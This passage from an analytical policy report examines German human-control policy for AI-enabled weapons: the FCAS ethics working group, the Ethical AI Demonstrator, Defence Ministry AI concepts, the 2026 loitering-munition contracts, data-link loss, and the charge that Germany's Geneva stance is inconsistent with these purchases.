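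Participants hoped that better design would give the operator more time, because the cloud could deliver information earlier and flying the aircraft would no longer be the pilot's main task. This should help against a vehicle that a satellite spotted an hour ago, but it helps much less against one that has just switched on its radar. The SA-22 can be ready for action within five minutes, and one participant, speaking from an operator's perspective, thought it rather unlikely that a pilot could ever give events on the ground five minutes of undivided attention.

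If there is no time to think during the attack, people have to think beforehand. FCAS Forum (2021), the minutes of the next meeting, similarly notes that most answers depended on factors known before the mission, and that direct interaction between human and machine was "not required in every action". This fits the mission framework in the French-German paper of 2021. But it is a different kind of control from the one Grohs had described, because a planner who approves attacks on SA-22s in a certain valley has not looked at the particular truck that the drone then hits.

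### Bans, France and Geneva

After Koch's talk in 2020, someone asked whether autonomous weapons were or should be part of FCAS planning, arguing that nobody could stop the arms race. One speaker replied that Germany needed to protect its airspace against drones and that one has to understand a threat to control it, so it would be "obstructive to ban technologies across the board". Another speaker agreed, adding that mines are autonomous weapons too and that the ethics depend on how people use them. The minutes name none of these speakers, so the view cannot be attributed to either ministry.

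The objection barely applies to Germany's proposal, which would not restrict the underlying technology. It is stronger against the wider bans that campaigners want. But mines are a poor example, because Germany belongs to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines no matter how carefully an army uses them.

France was the harder problem for the group. Reyels, who by then headed the Foreign Office's cyber policy coordination staff, explained that the French were less critical of technology, held their armed forces in high regard and were more willing to intervene abroad. But there was common ground, since human control was a basic principle for the French forces and their defence minister had said that the Terminator would not parade on 14 July. Reyels advised that Paris might accept guidelines more readily than legally binding rules, and that Germany should not burden its partners with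 its own domestic argument. This was close to Germany's line at the time in Geneva, where one participant described the two countries' positions as "quite hardened".

Eight months later, France and Germany submitted their joint paper. The minutes don't show that the group had any part in the paper. The head of Spain's FCAS project office attended the October 2021 meeting, but no French official appears on any participant list up to 2023. France had its own ethics committee. One participant said that about 80 per cent of its members came from the French defence ministry and that outsiders had seen little of its work.

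The October 2021 meeting included a briefing on the Geneva talks. The agenda lists Albrecht von Wittke, the Foreign Office's head of conventional arms control; General Christian Leitges, by then the Defence Ministry's head of FCAS; and Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. The group heard about the joint paper and the 11 guiding principles that the CCW had endorsed in 2019, so the people running FCAS knew what the diplomats had proposed. Nobody is on record as seeing a conflict between the proposed ban and the aircraft, which is unsurprising given how little the ban would cover.

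### The white paper and the missing chapter

Azzano and colleagues identified eight uses of AI in FCAS:

- mission planning and execution
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets
- building a picture of the overall situation
- flight guidance, navigation and control, including for swarms
- assessing threats and aiming weapons
- cyber security
- training operators
- cutting maintenance and other lifetime costs

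They considered the last three relatively unproblematic ethically. To examine the rest, they used ALTAI, a checklist that an expert group appointed by the European Commission had written for AI in general. Its seven chapters contain 131 questions, including whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether anyone regularly checks that users understand its decisions.

They tried the checklist on only one of the eight uses, target recognition, and on only two chapters, transparency and accountability. Around 90 per cent of the questions in those chapters were "totally applicable", which means that they were relevant to FCAS, not that FCAS had good answers to them. In the slides for the April 2021 meeting, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the presenters acknowledged that they had only "partially applied" the list. The five chapters left for later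 included the one on human agency and oversight, although the white paper calls meaningful human control the most crucial factor in the debate.

At the meeting, a participant complained that the checklist was general enough to apply equally well to Facebook, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. The suggested remedy was to examine each use in detail with pilots and others affected, then give the engineers clear ethical requirements as standards.

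The white paper shows that Airbus did not yet have a settled concept for human control when a drone loses its data link, releases a weapon or comes across a target nobody had planned for. The Airbus staff who wrote it expected the individual uses to converge "almost inevitably" towards more autonomy, as critics of armed drones had predicted. They still thought that an informed and accountable person could keep control of the system as a whole.

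### What a 90 per cent match is worth

Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* says the demonstrator would let pilots experience real AI in a simulated attack and lay the foundations for certifying FCAS later. In the simulation, software looks for an SA-22 and gives the probability, as a percentage, that it has found one. The operator can confirm the target, reject it or ask for more information.

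In October 2021, participants disagreed about displaying percentages. The legal side argued that rules of engagement will never name a figure at which a pilot may fire, and that the pilot has to be sure and is legally responsible. The operator's side replied that nobody is ever sure, and that pilots in fog or under stress act on probabilities even without AI. Others warned that 80 per cent sounds high to some people and low to others, and that people who see 90 per cent tend to conclude that the object is the target. One suggestion was to display the share of users who had come to the same judgement instead.

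What the figure means depends on the surroundings, though both sides took it more or less at face value. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of SA-22s and wrongly marks 10 per cent of similar trucks. In a valley with one SA-22 and 20 construction trucks, it will on average mark 0.9 launchers and 2 trucks, so a marked vehicle has about a 31 per cent chance of being a launcher. In a depot full of SA-22s, almost every vehicle it marked would be a launcher. A pilot with five seconds can't do this calculation, and the system can do it only if someone has given it an estimate of what else is likely to be in the valley.

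The developers had also discussed the example with the German air force, which confirmed that it would be "hopeless" to recognise the target without AI. This supports using the software but weakens the case for relying on a human in the loop, because a pilot who can't recognise the vehicle unaided can't really check the software's answer and must mostly take it on trust. The developers wanted the system to explain which features had led to its result, but at that stage they had only a mock-up. Koch had raised the same difficulty a year earlier, arguing that deep learning can identify an object but can't explain why it is that object, so nobody should use it to select targets "just like that".

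Even perfect identification would not by itself make an attack lawful. The developers conceded that their AI only helped to classify objects, and that distinguishing civilian from military targets was harder. The group set out to clarify this.

### Advice or requirement

Nothing in the minutes shows that any of this work became a design requirement. By October 2021, the air chiefs of the three countries had already approved the first common operational requirements for FCAS, while the demonstrator was still "a very first step". A year later, and still in March 2023, the group was asking what decisions an AI should be allowed to make at all. It also doubted whether IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for building ethical values into a design, fully suited FCAS. Airbus engineers may have used some of the ideas without saying so publicly. A binding rule would have had to come from the contracts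 or the Defence Ministry's own rules on AI.

This leaves the group open to the criticism that an industry-led panel makes a weapon look more legitimate without binding anyone. One of its two organisers, Florian Keisinger, ran the Airbus campaign for FCAS. In 2021, a participant suggested that, if necessary, the group call AI a "support system" when explaining it to the public. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who presented a method for ethical engineering to the group, said in 2020 that companies were desperately looking for principles they could "sell to the press".

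The FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* collects the members' reasons for taking part, which answer some of this. The theologian Ellen Ueberschär pointed out that many areas of digitalisation have no independent civic monitoring, and wanted to take the debate beyond expert circles. Isabel Sarasin, who worked on conventional arms control at the Foreign Office, said the ministry wanted global standards for autonomous functions in weapons and therefore needed to talk to everyone involved. Bruno Fichefeux, head of FCAS at Airbus, thought the project needed critical voices and should apply the results of the discussions. These are good reasons to hold a discussion, but only Fichefeux dealt with whether it would change the aircraft, and a contractor's good intentions are not binding. The best evidence that the group was more than a publicity exercise is probably that it published minutes recording the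 admission that there was no ethical guideline.

### After the fighter

The dispute between Airbus and Dassault over control of the fighter continued after the group's last publication. In June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to drop the joint aircraft (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Merz had publicly questioned whether a crewed fighter of this kind still made sense for the German air force.

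A German official insisted that the "actual core of FCAS" would continue as a European system, a "nervous system" connecting aircraft and drones, according to Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*. It is unclear how much substance this has. Rinke called the plan to keep the FCAS name for the remaining parts mainly symbolic, and the existing contracts were due to end in 2026, according to Sprenger's *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (2026). The German air force still regards networked weapons as decisive for future air warfare, as hartpunkt's *Luftwaffe sieht Vernetzung als entscheidenden Faktor künftiger Operationen* (2026) reported in October, so it will probably want something like the combat cloud whatever happens to FCAS.

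The working group has probably stopped meeting. The last meeting on its public list was on 31 March 2023, more than three years before the fighter was dropped.

In November 2026, the government was considering either joining the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme GCAP or developing a new fighter with Spain and Sweden, according to hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026). Defence Minister Boris Pistorius wants to choose a direction by the end of March 2027 (Linnemann, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, 2026). The choice also affects how much influence Germany has over human control of the jet. Italy's defence minister reportedly wanted to admit Germany to GCAP only as an observer, though the Italian government later described this as a first step towards full membership. As an observer, Germany would have no role in designing the jet, so it could set rules for how its own pilots use the software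 but not for how the software works.

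## Defence Ministry papers on military AI and the purchase of loitering munitions

Germany began to order loitering munitions in 2026. The makers are German companies and the army set its own requirements, so the Defence Ministry was free to write human control into the contracts, whereas Germany can't decide alone how the software in a joint fighter works. It is hard to tell from the ministry's public statements what rules it had to include in the munitions contracts.

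### Principle, concept and rule

German statements about human control differ in who has to follow them. A political principle describes what a government wants, and the next government can drop it without breaking any law. An internal concept sets out procedures for a ministry's own staff, and the ministry can rewrite it without outside approval. Breaking a binding rule has legal consequences, whether for states under a treaty, soldiers under a service regulation or companies under a contract.

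Successive coalition agreements oppose weapons beyond human control as a matter of political principle. The Defence Ministry's clearest statement is also one of political principle, and appears in *Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, the Bundesregierung's written reply sent to the AfD in February 2024. The government promised that the principle of human control would always apply to every Bundeswehr weapon, including future ones with autonomous functions, but it named no regulation that would put the promise into practice.

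The army's own papers have less authority. The Army Concepts and Capabilities Development Centre (Amt für Heeresentwicklung), which published a position paper on AI in land forces in 2019, can propose what the army should have but can't commit the navy, the air force or Germany's diplomats. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, an essay for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Sauer wrote that the centre's papers on future land forces give autonomous weapons a prominent place but use definitions that researchers and diplomats no longer use.

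The ministry's concept "Künstliche Intelligenz" covers its whole area of responsibility. On 31 March 2026 the Bundesregierung told the AfD that the concept ran to 46 pages plus annexes, set the framework for testing and using AI lawfully and reliably, and contained explicit requirements for responsible use. The reply quoted none of these requirements, so it is unclear from the reply whether the concept deals with the approval of a strike. The ministry has apparently not published the text, so outsiders can't hold the ministry to the requirements, though officials and soldiers may well have to obey parts of it.

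The concept also came late. Brink and Stenglin report in *KI im Militär* that the Bundeswehr had already decided to buy loitering munitions when it still lacked an AI strategy and the ministry was promising a concept for the autumn. By March 2026 the government had created the post of Chief AI Officer, and that month it described its governance of AI as established. But it said that guidelines for weighing the risks of using AI against the risks of not using it were yet to follow from the concept.

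In February 2025 the previous government told the CDU/CSU, then in opposition, that it supported a legally binding international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Defence Ministry sent the reply, *Rolle neuer Aufklärungs- und Wirkmöglichkeiten in der Bundeswehr* (Bundesregierung, 2025), which went further than the working paper Germany had submitted in Geneva three months earlier.

### The missing national policy

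Dahlmann (2023), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, told a Bundestag subcommittee that Germany's national guidance for its position in Geneva was essentially two sentences in the coalition agreement. The United States had issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and a French ethics commission had published a detailed report. Dahlmann did not agree with everything in these papers, but said that parliament and the public could at least respond to them. In Germany, companies were largely free to decide what role people would play in weapons with autonomous functions.

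Sauer had made much the same complaint. Since consensus in Geneva was so unlikely, he wanted Germany to reverse the usual order by regulating itself first and then arguing for international rules with more credibility.

Sauer's policy would first require the Bundeswehr to keep effective human control over its weapons. People would have to be able to foresee a weapon's effects and manage them at any time, and others would have to be able to trace those effects back to a responsible person, but the weapon would not have to be remotely controlled. Germany would give up weapons whose design can't guarantee such control, along with autonomous weapons that target only people, for instance by their facial features, body heat or gait.

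Officers would then work out procedures for each setting. A frigate on the high seas could defend itself automatically against hypersonic missiles. If infantry used a loitering munition in a town, a person would have to choose the target and decide to attack it. Dahlmann also wanted to regulate design, because the layout of the controls and the choice of training data affect how well an operator can intervene later.

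Such a policy would be much stricter than the ban Germany seeks internationally, because it would rule out a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by their body heat, even if a commander had ordered its mission.

Opponents of such limits worry mainly about fighting Russia under rules that Russia ignores. The CDU/CSU asked in 2025 how the Bundeswehr could prepare for such an enemy if Germany restricted its own autonomous weapons. Sauer thought the Bundeswehr would lose very little, since it would not use autonomous weapons against people anyway and could still use all the others under human control.

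In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, a study for the Bundeswehr think tank GIDS, Werner (2026) expects the greatest military potential from weapons that search for and attack targets without supervision. Werner argues that critics compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who stays rational under fire, while real soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear or anger, which software doesn't feel. If a well-tested weapon is used properly but fails in an unforeseen way, Werner adds, nobody is to blame, as with a soldier's unavoidable mistake.

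But Werner concedes that software still has fundamental difficulties with proportionality, the legal duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. This is a large concession because attacks in towns, where Sauer wanted a person to decide, often depend on that judgement.

Sauer probably underestimates how much effectiveness a military loses if an operator has to choose every target, because an enemy can then stop the attack by jamming the radio link. Werner makes a similar point about the German navy's planned uncrewed missile ships, which would be nearly useless if they could not navigate and defend themselves after losing contact. Whoever writes a national policy will have to decide how much effectiveness to give up when contact is lost.

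### Three contracts

The Bundestag's Budget Committee approved the first two contracts on 25 February 2026, for the HX-2 from Helsing and the Virtus from Stark Defence. DroneXL (2026), citing procurement documents seen by the *Financial Times*, put each first order at €269 million, with options that could raise Helsing's contract to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. The committee approved a third munition, Rheinmetall's FV-014, on 15 April, according to Janes. DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026) put the expected firm order at almost €300 million. On these figures, the three first orders total roughly €840 million.

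The committee capped the February contracts at €1 billion each instead of releasing the full sums, and it must vote again before the ministry can exceed that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*, based on a report by the news agency dpa, mentions a single limit of €1 billion and adds that the ministry must first report back on the purchases. Opposition members also asked what influence the American investor Peter Thiel, who is close to Donald Trump, would have on Stark.

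The reported conditions all concern money, whereas the 2022 conditions for the Heron TP's missiles included a ban on targeted killings. Tobias Pflüger of the anti-militarist group IMI complained in *Vor der Beschaffungsentscheidung* (2026), written just before the February vote, that nobody was talking any more about the ethical criteria that had been central to the drone debate. He seems to be right, although the Bundeswehr still needs a mandate from parliament for any armed deployment.

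Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) reports that the ministry also wanted an "innovation clause" to keep the drones' technology up to date for years. The clause is sensible for a weapon that could soon be obsolete, but it means that the software will keep changing after parliament has voted. Researchers had warned in 2021 that an update alone could remove the human decision from an armed drone. Under the reported conditions, the ministry needs a new vote to spend more money, but it apparently doesn't need one to change what the operator does.

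The German brigade in Lithuania will receive the munitions first. The army wants one battery ready in 2027 and five more units by 2029. In September 2026, Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported that deliveries would start soon.

### When the data link fails

In 2024 the German government defined loitering munition as a guided missile that searches an area for ground targets and attacks one after an operator has released it. Because the operator had "continuous" control, the government considered the weapon comparable to others the Bundeswehr had used for years, and the Defence Ministry planned no new public debate. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that both the HX-2 and the Virtus use AI to recognise targets.

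A crew might send a loitering munition to a wood where scouts have reported tanks. The software marks a vehicle, the operator checks the video and approves the attack, and the munition dives on the tank. Because a person has chosen the target, this is not an autonomous weapon by the usual functional definition. It fits the government's middle category because the software helps to find the target.

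If the link fails just after release and the munition follows the tank by itself, the operator can't call off the attack when a civilian car stops next to the tank. Although the operator did not keep control to the end, the weapon stays in the middle category because a person selected this particular tank, and soldiers have long used missiles they can't recall.

If the link fails before the operator has approved an attack, what happens next depends on the munition's design. It may break off its mission, which keeps it under human control but allows the enemy to protect a tank by jamming the link. If it is instead designed to keep searching and attack the first tank it recognises, it selects its own target. Werner notes that loitering munitions could work this way, with no human in the loop. This would contradict what the government told parliament in 2024.

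However, the ban would not clearly cover it, because a commander has set the area, the type of target and the duration. The main public obstacle to such a weapon in the Bundeswehr is therefore the 2024 promise that an operator will release every strike, a political principle that the ministry could revise. Neither that reply nor the one of March 2026 covers what happens if the operator loses the link to the weapon.

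Drones often lose contact with their operators in Ukraine. IMI quotes a Bloomberg report that jamming near the front had cut off HX-2 drones in this way. Helsing called the first hit rates encouraging but said it was too early to draw conclusions. The Bundeswehr will receive a different version. It apparently expects a hit rate of at least 25 per cent in combat, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). The Bundeswehr's top general, Carsten Breuer, had reported more than 90 per cent in tests. Jamming is probably one reason for the gap between the two figures.

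An earlier delivery suggests how the government might classify a drone without a radio link. The Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) is a reply to questions from AfD members, who said that neither radio nor GPS would steer an AI drone from Helsing that Germany wanted to send to Ukraine. A month later the Bundesregierung told the CDU/CSU that the 4,000 drones were not fully autonomous weapons. If the AfD's description was correct, the government does not think a drone is outside human control just because it has no radio control. That position is defensible if a person picks the target before launch.

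Even when the link works, the operator's approval may add little. Werner describes Uranos KI, a system that merges data from radars, drones and cameras to detect enemy forces. The brigade in Lithuania is also the first to use this system, and the Bundeswehr intends to connect it to weapons later so that an attack can begin as quickly as possible. An operator would then confirm a target that one program had found and another had recognised, with little time to question either result.

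### The answer of 31 March 2026

The AfD asked how the two ministries kept their positions coherent when Germany argued for bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for "exactly these autonomous systems". The Bundesregierung replied with its three categories and said that the responsible units ensured coherence by working closely together.

The categories do answer the question as the AfD put it, because NATO's standards can apply to weapons that Germany does not want to ban. But the government did not say which category its new loitering munitions belong to. The claim about working relations is credible, since officials from both ministries had sat together in the FCAS working group for years, but officials can be in close contact and still leave a disagreement unresolved. In its reply, the government named neither a policy that both ministries must follow nor anyone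 who decides when they disagree.

When the AfD asked what lessons the government drew from the long debate over armed drones, the government answered that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons to be able to defend the country in future, and that the Bundeswehr always complied with the law and its rules of engagement. This answer gave a reason to buy the weapons rather than a lesson from the debate. Dahlmann had drawn the lesson in 2023 that the next public debate should not last ten years and that the Defence Ministry should not take the lead in running it. The ministry seems to have concluded in 2024 that the old debate had made a new one unnecessary. But the old debate was about an aircraft whose crew finds and selects the targets, and it settled little about software that does part of this work.

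The government's other answers gave just as little detail. When asked who is responsible if a software error leads to an attack on civilians, it said it could only assess individual cases. Asked whether manufacturers had to disclose their source code, it referred to contractual safeguards for key technologies.

The AfD treated human control mainly as a handicap, so the ministry had little reason to explain to the party how strict that control would be. In one useful answer, the government said that it influences the training of AI software through its contracts with suppliers. It could use the same contracts to require that a munition break off its mission when the link fails, which would bind at least the manufacturer.

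### The charge of inconsistency

Critics who accuse Germany of preaching one thing in Geneva and buying another rely on three premises:

1. Germany asks all states to give up weapons beyond human control.
2. The Bundeswehr is buying weapons that find targets with AI and could attack them without a person's approval.
3. A state should not acquire what it asks others to give up.

Few would dispute the last of these, and Germany does call for such a ban. The premise about the purchases is part fact, part possibility. The munitions recognise targets, but whether they could attack without approval depends on their design and on later updates. The government has said that an operator will always release them.

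None of these weapons falls under Germany's proposed ban, as the government can point out. The ban covers weapons "beyond human control", a much narrower category than weapons that can act "without a person's approval", which is what the accusation describes. The charge in its simple form, that Germany is buying what it wants to outlaw, is therefore wrong.

Critics can answer that the ban is too narrow to affect any German programme, so Germany's compliance proves nothing. The example of the lost link supports them, because the ban could permit even a munition that picks its own tank. But they are then objecting that Germany's rule is too weak rather than that Germany breaks it. A defender of the ban could point out that preventive bans are meant to come before anyone owns the weapon, as when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995. The comparison is imperfect, since some armies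 had been developing such lasers and so had something to give up.

Both sides tend to overlook that Germany's proposal also includes rules for weapons with autonomous functions, and these would apply to the HX-2, the Virtus and the FV-014. Germany would fail a standard it proposed in 2021 if, for example, the Bundeswehr's operators could not predict what their munition would do after losing its link. The government's replies to parliament contain too little information to show whether Germany meets that standard.
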